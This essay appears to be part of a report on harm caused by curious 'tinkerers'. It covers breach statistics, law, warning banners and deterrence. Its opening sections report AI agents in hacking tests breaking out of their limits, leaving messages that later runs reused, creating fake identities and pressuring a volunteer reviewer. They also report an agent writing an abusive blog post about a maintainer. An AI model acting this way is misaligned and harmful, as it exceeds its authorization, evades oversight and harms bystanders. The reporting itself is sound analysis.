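Anthropic's total covers every run it identified in which a model could have obtained internet access, across many kinds of hacking test, while AISI's covers one hard challenge with the internet connection open and the filters off. Anthropic also counted only cases where a model got into a real organization's systems, whereas AISI counted any action outside the test's limits, including failed attempts. AISI's count would probably have been much lower under Anthropic's standard.

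AISI's runs also affected each other. One agent left public messages, accounts and instructions behind, and later agents found and reused them, so the 10 runs are not 10 independent failures. Most of the activity was part of a single line of action by Mythos 5.

| What went wrong | Number | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, runs with a break-in (July report) | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
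| Anthropic, runs with a break-in (later assessment) | 7 | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI, runs with an unauthorized action, all models | 10 | 122 runs | 1 in 12 |
| AISI, the same for Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
| AISI, the same for GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 runs | 1 in 35 |

The second row comes from a wider search that Anthropic ran after finding the fourth incident. This search included many records unrelated to hacking. The number of bad runs rose from six to seven, but the apparent rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000 because Anthropic had searched so many more transcripts.

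The AISI rows are more useful because the models faced similar conditions. They suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal. However, 43 and 35 runs are small samples, and the messages left for later agents could have inflated the figure for Mythos 5.

### What this means for amateurs

If organizations with security teams have such accidents, people at home probably will too. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the testers' containment had failed in different ways, but none of them had been monitoring their agents properly. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* adds that the testers took at least several days, and sometimes months, to notice. Most hobbyists have no monitoring team, and the operator of MJ Rathbun had set things up so that he wouldn't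 get messages.

The main reply is that the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary users can't switch off. Anthropic later found that the public filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and that those in its coding product would have blocked two. The testers also told the models to attack something, whereas a hobbyist using an agent to tidy a mailbox does not. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American. She thinks that talk of AI going rogue hides the human decisions behind these incidents, and that the more immediate danger comes from people who deliberately equip agents to do harm.

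This is a good reason not to apply the test figures to hobbyists, and it makes accidental break-ins by public models less likely. But a filter for cyberattacks would not have stopped MJ Rathbun's nasty blog post or the visa applications, because neither involved hacking. The boy in the Bandai case got his program from ChatGPT, a public product, despite whatever safeguards it had in November 2025. An amateur's agent is probably more likely to harm someone through ordinary-looking activity, such as posting, emailing and filling in forms, than through a break-in.

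The reply also depends on people using hosted models. Transformer warns that open-weight models with similar hacking abilities and no safeguards may arrive soon. An amateur using one would then work in conditions like AISI's, with an open connection and no filter, but would have no security team to notice unusual traffic.

Developers could make the models more cautious, and Anthropic's newer ones behaved better in its simulations. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the problem may be hard to fix, since several developers have had it despite "multibillion-dollar incentives" to avoid it.

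Nobody has measured how often hobbyists' agents go wrong. Even at Anthropic's lower rate of one in 23,500, a million runs would produce about 43 incidents. The rate could be far lower for everyday tasks, and most incidents could be trivial.

### What AI changes

These cases only partly support the common claim that AI lets beginners do what once took an expert. Morris had to write his worm himself, while MJ Rathbun's operator needed only a few sentences of plain English to set an agent working on other people's software. But the boy in the Bandai case had years of practice and found the flaw without ChatGPT. Jiji Press's account doesn't make clear whether he needed ChatGPT to write the program or it only saved him an evening's programming.

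AI's speed is also new only in work that used to require thought. The Bandai program cancelled about 207 accounts a minute, but ordinary software has always been able to repeat one action quickly. MJ Rathbun, however, could research a stranger and write about him at length within hours of a rejection. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, or about one every ten seconds for two days, so a person checking the logs each morning would have been thousands of events behind.

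The biggest difference is that agents do things nobody chose. Morris misjudged how fast his worm would copy itself, but it did only the kinds of things he had programmed. If Shambaugh's most likely explanation is right, the operator of MJ Rathbun never chose to attack anyone. AISI's staff didn't foresee that a hacking exercise would lead to fake identities and pressure on a volunteer reviewer. A careful worm author could list what the program might do and limit each action, but an agent's owner can't write a complete list, so the chance of an accident and the damage it would cause are harder to estimate. Blame is also harder to assign, although Martin argues that people must answer for agents because people create them and give them their tasks.

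Agents can do harm while the people who started them are asleep, as worms already could. The agent MJ Rathbun kept running for 51 hours after posting its attack. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, and the company didn't discover the January incident until August. An unattended agent can also try another approach when one fails, which a worm that had run out of vulnerable machines could not do.

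An agent could be safer than a worm in one respect, because it can react to evidence that it is hurting someone. Google's model stopped after the systems turned out to belong to real companies, and so did the newest of the models in Anthropic's July report. But a curious owner who is asleep can't rely on this, because when Anthropic re-ran that model from earlier points in the same incident, it continued the attack in most of the repeats.

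## What share of harm comes from curiosity

The worms, drones and runaway agents described so far are known because somebody chose to investigate or write about them, so they can't show what share of harm tinkerers cause. A few organizations keep much larger collections of incidents that record something about motive or intent, but none is meant to count tinkerers, and each leaves out much of what a tinkerer might do.

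### Motives in Verizon's breach report

The telecoms company Verizon gathers anonymized cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurance brokers. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Financial gain was a motive in about 88% of breaches and espionage in about 13%.

Those two figures add up to 101% because one breach can have several motives. If 87 of 100 breaches were only for money, 12 were only for espionage and one was for both, the totals would be 88 and 13, and no breach would be left for curiosity alone. But if ten breaches had both motives, 78 would be only for money and three only for espionage, which leaves nine for something else. Based on these two figures, anywhere from zero to 12% of breaches could have had neither motive.

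Verizon's coders use the VERIS vocabulary, whose *Actor Variables* (2014) tells them to choose every motive that applies. VERIS groups curiosity with fun and pride, so even an exact figure would mix people like Morris with people who break in to show off.

Verizon's breakdowns by type of breach and by industry suggest that the category is small.

| Breaches | Financial | Espionage | Fun, curiosity or pride | Other motives listed |
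|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege misuse | 33% | 4% | 2% | Convenience 60%, grudge 4%, other 2% |
| Basic attacks on web applications | 74% | 23% | None listed | Ideology 3% |
| Education | 78% | 21% | None listed | Ideology 2% |
| Healthcare | 99% | 2% | None listed | None |

Privilege misuse means abusing access granted by an employer. Verizon confirmed 766 such breaches, so 2% is about 15 cases at most, and fewer if investigators didn't learn the motive in some of them. Convenience was 30 times as common a motive as fun. A typical example is an employee who emails company files to a personal account to work from home. That employee means no harm but isn't experimenting either, so most people in this group who meant no harm weren't acting out of curiosity.

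The data make tinkerers look rarer than they are. Verizon's chart of motives covers 18,175 breaches, while its chart of who was responsible covers 22,345, so about 19% of the breaches are missing from the motive chart. Some of those are probably employees' mistakes, which have no motive to record. But an intruder who looked around and left would also leave investigators little evidence of a motive. This year Verizon also collected data in bulk on big extortion and espionage campaigns, and it warns that ransomware may be overrepresented.

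The definition of a breach matters even more. Verizon counts a breach only if data reached someone who wasn't authorized to have it. The Morris worm clogged thousands of computers without disclosing anyone's files, so it would count as an incident but not a breach. An AI agent's abusive blog post would probably not count as either.

### Pupils who break into school systems

Schools have many curious people with access to computers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, analyzed 215 reports of insider breaches in the education sector between January 2022 and August 2024. Students caused 57% of them, or about 123, according to the ICO's *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks* (2025).

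Most of these students needed little skill. Stolen login details accounted for 30% of the 215 incidents, and students were responsible for 97% of those, or about 63 cases. They often guessed a weak password or found one on paper. Only 5% of all incidents involved sophisticated techniques.

The ICO is much vaguer about why they did it. It lists dares, notoriety, financial gain, revenge and rivalries as reasons children hack, but not curiosity, and it doesn't say how many cases each reason accounts for. The clearest tinkerers are three Year 11 pupils, aged 15 or 16, who broke into a system holding information on more than 1,400 students. They said they were interested in cybersecurity and wanted to test their skills. In another case, a student used a staff login to access the records of more than 9,000 people and viewed, changed or deleted information. Curiosity could explain viewing the records,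 but it's harder to see it as the reason for deleting them.

The 57% is a share of insider cases, so it excludes attacks by outsiders. In Verizon's data, insiders were involved in 22% of education breaches. If students made up 57% of those insiders too, they would account for about 13% of all education breaches. If half of those students were merely curious, tinkerers would account for about 6%.

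Verizon lists no education breaches committed for fun. Its figures cover many countries and aren't limited to schools, so the two sources needn't agree, but the most likely explanation is that they draw on reports of different events. A school that catches a pupil using a teacher's password may have to tell the regulator, but it has little reason to hire a forensic firm, the sort of contributor Verizon relies on.

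### What AI incident collections record about intent

The AI Incident Database accepts reports of AI harm from experts and the public, and its editors review them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents, and the database has since grown to about 1,600. Three attempts to classify the incidents by intent gave very different results.

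| Who classified the incidents | Number | Intentional | Unintentional | Unclear or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, using CSET's categories | 100 | 4% | 72% | 24% |
| A language model, using MIT's categories | 988 | 42% | 57% | 1% |
| A language model, for MIT's incident tracker | 1,600 | About half | Not stated | Not stated |

Much of the jump from 4% to about half comes from a change of question. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, annotators chose "accident" when harm arose because the *system* acted unexpectedly. A hobbyist's runaway agent would fit, but so would a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian while its owner was commuting. The same page lists "amateur" end users in 73 incidents, but "amateur" there means that the product was meant for the general public, so the figure is not a count of tinkerers.

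MIT's categories depend on whether the harm was an expected result. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 560 unintentional incidents and 416 intentional ones. Many of the unintentional ones must be ordinary product failures, since the largest group by subject is 253 incidents in which a system was not capable or robust enough.

A researcher could use MIT's categories to look for incidents that were unintentional and caused by a human, but this would miss some tinkerers. For example, although the operator of MJ Rathbun started the experiment, someone classifying the attack on Shambaugh could reasonably name the agent as the main cause.

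The mix of incidents has changed as well. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the tracker, the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. The AI Incident Database (2026) attributes its many deepfake scam entries to the number of such scams the press reports, and it also reports a cluster of incidents involving AI agents. A rising share of intentional harm could therefore mean that fraud is growing, that reporters are more interested in it, or both.

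A language model can classify every incident, though with some loss of accuracy. In spot checks of an early version of the tool, Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, found that its severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, nobody has yet completed a systematic validation. A better model would help, but it still couldn't recover a motive that the news article never mentioned.

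The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger monitor based entirely on news. Language models pick out the relevant events and fill in details such as the type of harm, its severity and who suffered it. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* does not list intent among these details. The monitor's entry on the 15-year-old in the Bandai case, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected*, records economic and reputational harm but no motive.

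In December 2026 the OECD's *AIM* page listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. Hazards include events that haven't hurt anyone, such as a former OpenAI researcher's recent warning that AI could make asset prices collapse, so dividing a number of tinkerers by 19,533 would give a meaningless percentage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as cyberattacks and child safety, but these themes don't distinguish curiosity from malice.

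Slattery and colleagues took the risks in MIT's AI Risk Repository from papers and frameworks, and a risk can appear in dozens of them without ever having hurt anyone. The repository's even split between intentional and unintentional risks therefore gives little support to the incident tracker's figure.

All the incident collections depend heavily on the press. Atherton told TIME that the world's reporting on AI harms is "a fraction of the lived realities". Laws that require companies to report incidents don't make up for the missing coverage, because they apply only to the most serious ones. Reporters also prefer strange stories, so an agent that publicly insults a programmer gets international coverage while one that deletes a neighbor's spreadsheet gets none. This preference could exaggerate the role of tinkerers just as easily as hide it.

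### Missing accidents and doubtful motives

Small accidents are the easiest to miss. The ICO says about 5% of 14-year-olds admit to hacking. Across Britain that would be tens of thousands of children, compared with about 123 reported student incidents in 32 months. Much of the hacking probably harmed nobody, but some must have caused trouble that a teacher or parent sorted out without reporting it.

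Suppose tinkerers cause 200 of 1,000 incidents and attackers cause the other 800. If victims report half of the attacks but only a tenth of the tinkerers' accidents, the records will contain 400 attacks and 20 accidents. Tinkerers will then appear to cause about 5% of incidents rather than 20%.

On the other hand, some culprits will raise the figure by falsely claiming curiosity, which sounds better than theft and may bring a lighter punishment. If just 5% of the 400 recorded attackers did so and people believed them, that would add 20 false tinkerers to the 20 real ones. The recorded share would rise to nearly 10%, which is closer to the truth, but only because two errors partly cancel. The three Year 11 pupils may well have been honest when they said they were testing their skills, though a pupil who had wanted to read a classmate's file would have had good reason to give the same answer.

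In many cases nobody has asked the culprit why they did it, so investigators infer the motive from what happened. This is easy when there is a ransom note. When an intruder has only looked around, investigators may reasonably guess that the motive was money, because they know most intruders want money. The breach then enters the statistics as financially motivated.

### How one accident can change the answer

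Even a correct count of incidents would not show how much of the damage tinkerers cause, because a few incidents may account for most of it. In an invented example, tinkerers cause 100 of 1,000 incidents a year, all by accident, and the other 900 are attacks that cost $110,000 each on average. If each accident costs $10,000, tinkerers cause 1% of the damage. If one of those accidents costs $150 million instead, they cause about 60%.

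| | Ordinary year | Year with one large accident |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkerers' share of incidents | 10% | 10% |
| Losses from tinkerers | $1 million | $151 million |
| Losses from attackers | $99 million | $99 million |
| Tinkerers' share of losses | 1% | 60% |
| Average loss per tinkerer's accident | $10,000 | $1.5 million |
| Median loss per tinkerer's accident | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If the large accident happens once in 20 years on average, tinkerers cause about 8% of losses in the long run. A researcher with only one year of data would most likely report 1%, or 60% if the accident happened that year.

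Attackers can cause rare disasters too. If an attack on the scale of NotPetya added $10 billion to the second year, the tinkerers' share would drop from 60% to about 1.5%, even though they had done the same amount of damage. Rare disasters barely change the median loss, so it describes a typical accident well but is useless for estimating the total.

### A rough estimate

The best available counts support only a rough guess at the share of harm that comes from curiosity. Here, that share is out of all digital incidents in which someone's deliberate act, whether an attack or an experiment, harmed other people. This excludes slips, such as an email sent to the wrong person, and product failures.

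Verizon's breakdowns suggest that curiosity is a main motive in perhaps 0.5% to 2% of recorded cases. If attacks are two to five times as likely to be recorded as tinkerers' accidents, the true share is about 1% to 10%. Some recorded tinkerers will be attackers who falsely claimed to be curious, which is a reason to favor the lower half of that range. The share is probably much higher in some settings, such as schools or drone flying.

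A typical tinkerer's accident might do between a tenth and half as much damage as a typical attack, because attackers choose valuable targets and keep going. Combined with the range for frequency, this suggests that tinkerers cause roughly 0.1% to 5% of the damage in an ordinary year.

The long-run share could be much larger. It would reach a third if tinkerers caused an accident every 20 years that cost as much as ten years of attacks. No recorded accident has been nearly that costly, and even the Morris worm probably cost less than a thousandth as much as NotPetya. A third is therefore an upper limit, based on what AI agents or amateur biology might one day make possible. The record so far suggests a figure below 5%.

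Better records of ordinary cases would narrow the range of estimates for how often curiosity causes harm. The ICO could review its roughly 123 student cases, count the motives and note whether each came from a confession, other evidence or a guess. Incident databases could record separately whether someone meant to do the act and whether they meant to do the harm, so that a case like Morris's would no longer have to fit one label. A confidential survey of randomly chosen schools and companies would pick up accidents that nobody reported. Companies that host AI agents could publish the total number of runs and how many led to complaints.

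To estimate the share of damage that comes from curiosity, a careful investigation of the few largest losses each year would help more than a thousand more small cases. Insurers already know what many of these large losses cost, and courts sometimes hear sworn evidence about why the person did it, but somebody would have to match the insurers' figures to the court evidence.

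## Whether the curious can be steered: law, warnings, teaching and safe outlets

If tinkerers cause less than 5% of the damage, spending heavily on steering them makes little sense. But some measures cost very little, and learning that their experiments could hurt someone may be enough to make people who mean no harm change what they do.

### What Morris was guilty of

A federal jury convicted Robert Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. His sentence in 1990 was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine, plus the cost of supervising him. The Act applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes at least $1,000 of loss. Morris appealed, arguing that "intentionally" covered the whole offence, so prosecutors had to prove that he meant to cause the loss as well as to access the computers.

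The Second Circuit rejected Morris's argument in 1991. An earlier version of the law put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but when Congress rewrote it in 1986, it put "intentionally" only before the access. Some of the legislative record supported Morris, including a House committee's description of the new crime as "malicious damage", but the court gave more weight to the wording. Another appeals court rejected a similar argument in 1996, as Kerr notes in the *New York University Law Review*.

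Morris also said he had only gone beyond the permission he had, because he held accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court answered that he had used a hole in the network's mail program to get into other people's computers, rather than using the program to send mail. His worm also guessed passwords on machines where he had no account.

Congress wanted to spare people who stumble into someone else's files, but a tinkerer who goes in deliberately crosses the legal line on entry and takes the risk of whatever follows. The rule suits curious people fairly well, since they usually know whether they have permission but are often bad at predicting damage.

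A discussion published by the National Academies Press included the example of an imaginary user, Joe, who uploads a virus to a public bulletin board. The lawyer Mark Rasch said that, under the federal law of the time, Joe would not be guilty even if he meant to destroy everything on the computer, because he had permission to log in.

Congress has since amended the Act so that intent to damage affects the penalty, though meaning no harm still doesn't excuse a break-in. If the damage is serious enough, a first offender who causes it deliberately faces up to ten years in prison. Someone who breaks in deliberately and causes damage recklessly faces up to five, and someone who breaks in and causes damage without being reckless faces up to one. Morris would probably fall into the middle group, since Cornell's commission accused him of "reckless disregard".

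### Protection for good-faith testers

In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. Under the policy, breaking a website's terms of service is also not enough for a federal charge. The policy does not protect someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner, even if they call it research.

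Many tinkerers would get no protection either. A student who breaks in to see what is there isn't testing anything. Morris did want to expose weak security, but he didn't design his experiment to avoid harm. The policy therefore gives curious people who know about it a reason to plan their experiments carefully.

The policy is only an instruction to prosecutors and creates no right that a defendant can enforce in court. It also does not affect civil lawsuits under the same Act, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra.

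People who test AI models often have more to fear from the developer than from a prosecutor. Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies' policies in 2024 and found evidence of a way to appeal enforcement at only three. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Some of their evidence about researchers' fear comes from informal conversations with colleagues, so it leaves out anyone too worried to start testing.

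Under one proposal, companies would promise not to sue over good-faith research (a legal safe harbor) and not to penalize researchers' accounts for it (a technical safe harbor). Researchers whose accounts were penalized anyway would have a transparent way to appeal. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and leave other people's data alone. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith.

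Longpre and colleagues argue that this wouldn't shelter attackers, because protection would depend on what a person had done. That works well for lawsuits, which come afterwards, but less well for suspensions, because a company may have to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user will do with the answers. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and nonprofits vouch for researchers. A hobbyist may have nobody to vouch for them and would then depend more on the appeals process.

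Progress since 2024 has been mostly voluntary. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. A later paper with 34 authors, announced by the Knight Institute, called for shared standards for protecting researchers and reporting flaws. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs, launched a standard promise for AI testing. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over authorized research and to support researchers if someone else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne's chief legal officer said the 2022 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

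A tester still has to read each company's rules. Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared five developers' terms as of November 2025 and found that they varied substantially.

Legislators have done less. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a post by the advocacy project disclose.io, found no safe harbor for good-faith research in any of ten state measures, four of which had become law by August. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, had none either. Connecticut comes closest to providing one, because its definition of a cyberattack includes only unauthorized access. New York exempts accredited universities, but not independent researchers, from the duties it places on developers.

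### Who answers for an unwatched agent

The Morris ruling is harder to apply to AI agents. Morris wrote his worm to enter other people's computers, so he clearly intended the access. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a mailbox doesn't intend it to break into a server, even if it does. The Second Circuit noted that Congress had not wanted to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, so that person probably hasn't committed Morris's crime. The excuse gets weaker if they learn of the break-in and leave the agent running.

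The victim could still sue for negligence. A court would ask whether the owner had taken reasonable care, for example by limiting what the agent could access or checking on it often enough. Each publicized accident makes negligence easier to prove, because the next owner will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen a similar accident.

Owners are unlikely to succeed in shifting the blame to the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California law has barred people who develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

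To hold the owner liable, the victim still has to show that the owner was at fault, and may have to argue about how much of the fault was the developer's. The victim also has to find the owner, and MJ Rathbun's operator has stayed anonymous. A lawsuit over a few lost hours would also cost more than it recovered. Liability is likely to influence companies, which have money and a reputation to lose, more than hobbyists who have never thought about being sued.

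### Warning banners on decoy computers

Laws can't influence people who aren't thinking about them, so researchers have tested whether a reminder at the right moment helps. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up decoy computers, some of which displayed a warning once an intruder had broken in. They ran the experiment twice, recording 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers and then 3,768 on 502.

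Intrusions were significantly shorter on the computers that displayed the warning, but the warning did not make intruders leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions. On repeat visits, the effect was weaker for computers with high bandwidth, perhaps because these were more useful to someone planning further attacks.

A later randomized trial measured what intruders did once inside (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017, *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*). It found that a warning made intruders with limited privileges less likely to enter commands but had no such effect on those with full administrative control. Most intruders had full control, according to *Ruminations on Warning Banners, Deterrence, and System Intrusion Research*, a published commentary on the trial. The warning made no statistically significant difference overall, according to the Crime and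 Justice Research Alliance.

The trial didn't measure motive, so it doesn't show that the intruders with limited privileges were the curious ones. A thief may get only an ordinary user's password, and a curious student may find an administrator's.

Some of the intruders may have been automated programs rather than people. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) reviews this research and notes that critics have faulted it for not separating the two. A legal notice can't deter a program that tries thousands of passwords. If 70% of the intruders were programs and a warning persuaded half of the humans to stop, activity would fall by only 15%. The trials could therefore have understated the effect on people.

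The trials also showed the warning late, only to people who had already broken in. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite another experiment in which some warnings halved visits to a "barely legal" pornography website. Those visitors had put in no effort and could easily turn back. A tinkerer about to start an experiment is probably more like them than like an intruder who has just spent an hour getting in.

### Police advertisements and home visits

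British police tried to reach people before they did anything illegal. They were worried about "booters", websites that charge about $10 to $20 a month to overwhelm a victim's internet connection with traffic. Customers often use booters to knock other players out of online games. These customers are attackers because they want to disrupt somebody, but many think of it as a prank. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes the typical customer as young and inexperienced. Few visitors to booter sites that police had seized tried to hide where they were connecting from.

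From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements telling young people in Britain who searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks, that these attacks are illegal. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used decoy servers to count attacks and compared the trends in Britain and the United States. They set each country's attack count to 100 in June 2016 and measured the slope of each trend line.

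| Period | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2017 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| During the advertisements | −0.1 | 6.8 |

British attacks stopped growing while American ones grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the campaign ended. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements mainly kept new users away, but they note that something else could have caused the change.

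Several things could have stopped the growth in attacks on Britain. On December 19, 2017, just before the advertising campaign, a British court sentenced a teenager for offences connected with a large booter, and attacks on Britain were about 20% below the expected level for three weeks. The NCA was also visiting suspected users at home and running workshops, as Moneva and Leukfeldt point out. In January 2018 the advertisements appeared about 12,700 times and drew 517 clicks. People can absorb a warning without clicking on it, but this was a small campaign to have stopped the growth across a whole country.

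Moneva and Leukfeldt then tested seven later campaigns in six countries, using more than two million recorded attacks. They compared the change in each country during its campaign with the change in similar countries without one.

| Campaign | Estimated change in attacks | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, early 2021 | +6% | No |
| Netherlands, late 2021 | +30% | Yes |
| Denmark, 2021–22 | −27% | No |
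| Finland, 2021–22 | +14% | No |
| Norway, 2021–22 | −7% | No |
| Portugal, 2021–22 | −36% | Yes |
| Sweden, 2021–22 | +3% | No |

The two significant results point in opposite directions. With seven independent tests, at least one has about a 30% chance of looking significant by luck, so neither result is strong evidence alone. The method could also miss a modest benefit. In records from one booter, only 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If the same were true elsewhere, advertisements that cut a country's own attacks by 20% would reduce the recorded total by only about 10%. The British result is still encouraging, but it isn't a good reason to expect the same effect elsewhere.

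The advertisements belonged to the NCA's Cyber Choices program, which tells young people what the law forbids and shows them legal ways to use their skills. The program has also used visits and workshops for people who had bought attack tools or services. British police had made similar visits since at least 2015, when they called on about 50 people who had registered with a booter called LizardStresser. Registering wasn't a crime, so the visits were only warnings. The NCA has also run fake booter sites to collect the details of people who register, and British users can expect a warning, according to Computer Weekly's *National Crime Agency sting operation infiltrates cyber crime market*.

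A visit is promising for tinkerers because it is harder to ignore than an advertisement and can lead to a conversation about what the person was trying to do. But it costs far more per person, and the advertising studies can't separate the effect of visits from that of the NCA's other activities at the time.

### Growing out of it

Many young people stop without any intervention. Sarah Gordon interviewed and surveyed computer virus writers in the early 1990s, and in *The Generic Virus Writer* (1994) she described four types: the adolescent, the college student, the employed adult and the person who had stopped writing viruses. The adolescents and students reasoned about right and wrong much as others their age did, and many virus writers lost interest as they got older. Gordon was more worried about the adults who continued.

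Gordon could interview only people willing to talk to her, and a handful of detailed cases can't show what proportion stop or how soon. Her subjects also wrote viruses before there was much money in it, and a teenager who earns a living from stolen accounts has more reason to continue than a hobbyist did in 1994. Still, some famous cases fit the pattern. Morris became a professor and Samy Kamkar a security researcher, though people tend to remember the culprits who did well.

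Prevention programs are hard to judge because many young intruders stop as they get older. Suppose 80% would stop within two years anyway, and 85% stop after attending a workshop. The organizers could report that 85% of participants stopped, although the workshop changed the outcome for only 5 in 100. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need to assign about 900 people each to the workshop and a comparison group.

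If most tinkerers stop anyway, there is also less reason to punish them severely. A long sentence may keep a teenager from getting the job or university place that would have helped them stop. But a teenager can still do a great deal of harm with one experiment before growing out of it.

### Somewhere safe to experiment

A safe outlet lets people satisfy their curiosity without involving strangers. In a "capture the flag" contest, players break into computers that the organizers set up for the purpose. A practice range is an imitation network, cut off from real ones, where people can try attacks and defenses. In a supervised workshop, someone with experience can also explain why an experiment is a bad idea.

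Safe outlets such as contests and jailbreak bounties suit people whose main reward is solving the puzzle. A contest might have satisfied the three British pupils who said they broke into their school's records to test their skills. It offers much less to someone who wants to embarrass a particular classmate, or whose fun depends on the target being real.

One objection to safe outlets is that they also train people. Suppose a hypothetical hacking club has 1,000 members, 100 of whom would otherwise have broken into somebody's system. The club diverts 50 of them but gives nine of the other 900 the confidence to try, which leaves 59 intruders instead of 100. Their training may let each do more damage, and the club would increase total harm if the average damage per intruder rose by more than about 70%.

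Real clubs may do much better or worse than this. Membership figures can't show how well they work, because the people who join might have stayed out of trouble anyway. A better test would be to offer a limited number of places by lottery and compare later offences among those who got a place and those who didn't.

A club's effect should depend on what it teaches. Lessons on getting permission, setting limits and stopping an experiment help a tinkerer avoid accidents and are of little use to an attacker. Xerox's researchers made a mistake with their worm, much as Morris did with his, but they had built in a way to stop it. A course could teach that habit in an afternoon, and the habit applies just as well to running an AI agent.

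People with dangerous skills can later put them to good use. Three men in their early twenties wrote Mirai, a program used in some of the largest cyberattacks of 2016. In 2018 they received five years of probation and 2,500 hours of community service and were ordered to pay $127,000, a light sentence by American standards. According to Collier and colleagues, the three had helped investigators identify other suspects and helped companies deal with attacks. This is evidence that their skills were useful, but because they were attackers rather than tinkerers, it doesn't show that a contest would have kept them out of crime.

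A practice area also has to be properly isolated, which the AI companies' hacking exercises in 2026 were not. An amateur practice area with the same fault could be worse than none, because it would give its users a false sense of safety.

### How heavy punishment can fail

The threat of punishment deters only people who think it applies to them. Collier and colleagues report that booter users widely believe these attacks do little harm and are effectively legal. One booter had even advertised on Google, which probably made it look legitimate. Someone who believes this will read about a prison sentence for hacking and assume it concerns other people. Drone pilots who don't know the rules will likewise assume that the penalties don't apply to them.

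Collier and colleagues found that well-publicized court cases had no consistent effect on attacks. Making booters harder to find worked better, but only temporarily. After a popular forum closed its booter section in 2016, attacks were about 30% below the expected level for 13 weeks. After the FBI seized 15 web addresses and arrested three operators in December 2018, they were about 32% below it for ten weeks. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, a larger operation in December 2022 cut attacks by 20% to 40% for about six weeks, but a second wave the following May had almost no effect.

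Fear of arrest can also keep people quiet after an accident. It may be one reason Morris's warning was anonymous and he didn't telephone the affected universities.

Silence is especially harmful when the damage is spreading. Suppose a threat of prison prevents one in five accidents but makes the people who still cause one wait an extra hour before calling for help. If the damage doubles every hour, as the reach of Kamkar's worm roughly did, the remaining accidents do twice as much harm, and total harm rises by 60%. When an accident is already over, such as a drone collision, the delay matters less and the threat is more likely to be worthwhile.

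American aviation has a way to reduce this fear. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the FAA generally doesn't penalize an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The scheme excludes crimes and accidents, so it mostly collects near misses. A similar service for AI agents could let owners report, before anyone suffers a loss, that an agent has accessed a stranger's system.

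Defenders of tougher enforcement reply that people need to see what isn't allowed. If nobody gets into trouble for flying over a fire or breaking into a school's computer, the rule starts to seem like a formality, and warnings that mention it become less persuasive. The British advertisements could describe these attacks as crimes partly because police had arrested people for them. Attacks also fell briefly after some offenders were sentenced, including a drop of about 24% worldwide for three weeks after the British case in December 2017.

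This is a good argument for visible enforcement, but not necessarily severe enforcement. A drop that lasts three weeks suggests that people need frequent reminders, and police have the resources for many more home visits than prosecutions. A visit also makes the law clear to the person visited. If they carry on, they can't claim ignorance, and a court has better grounds for a heavy sentence.

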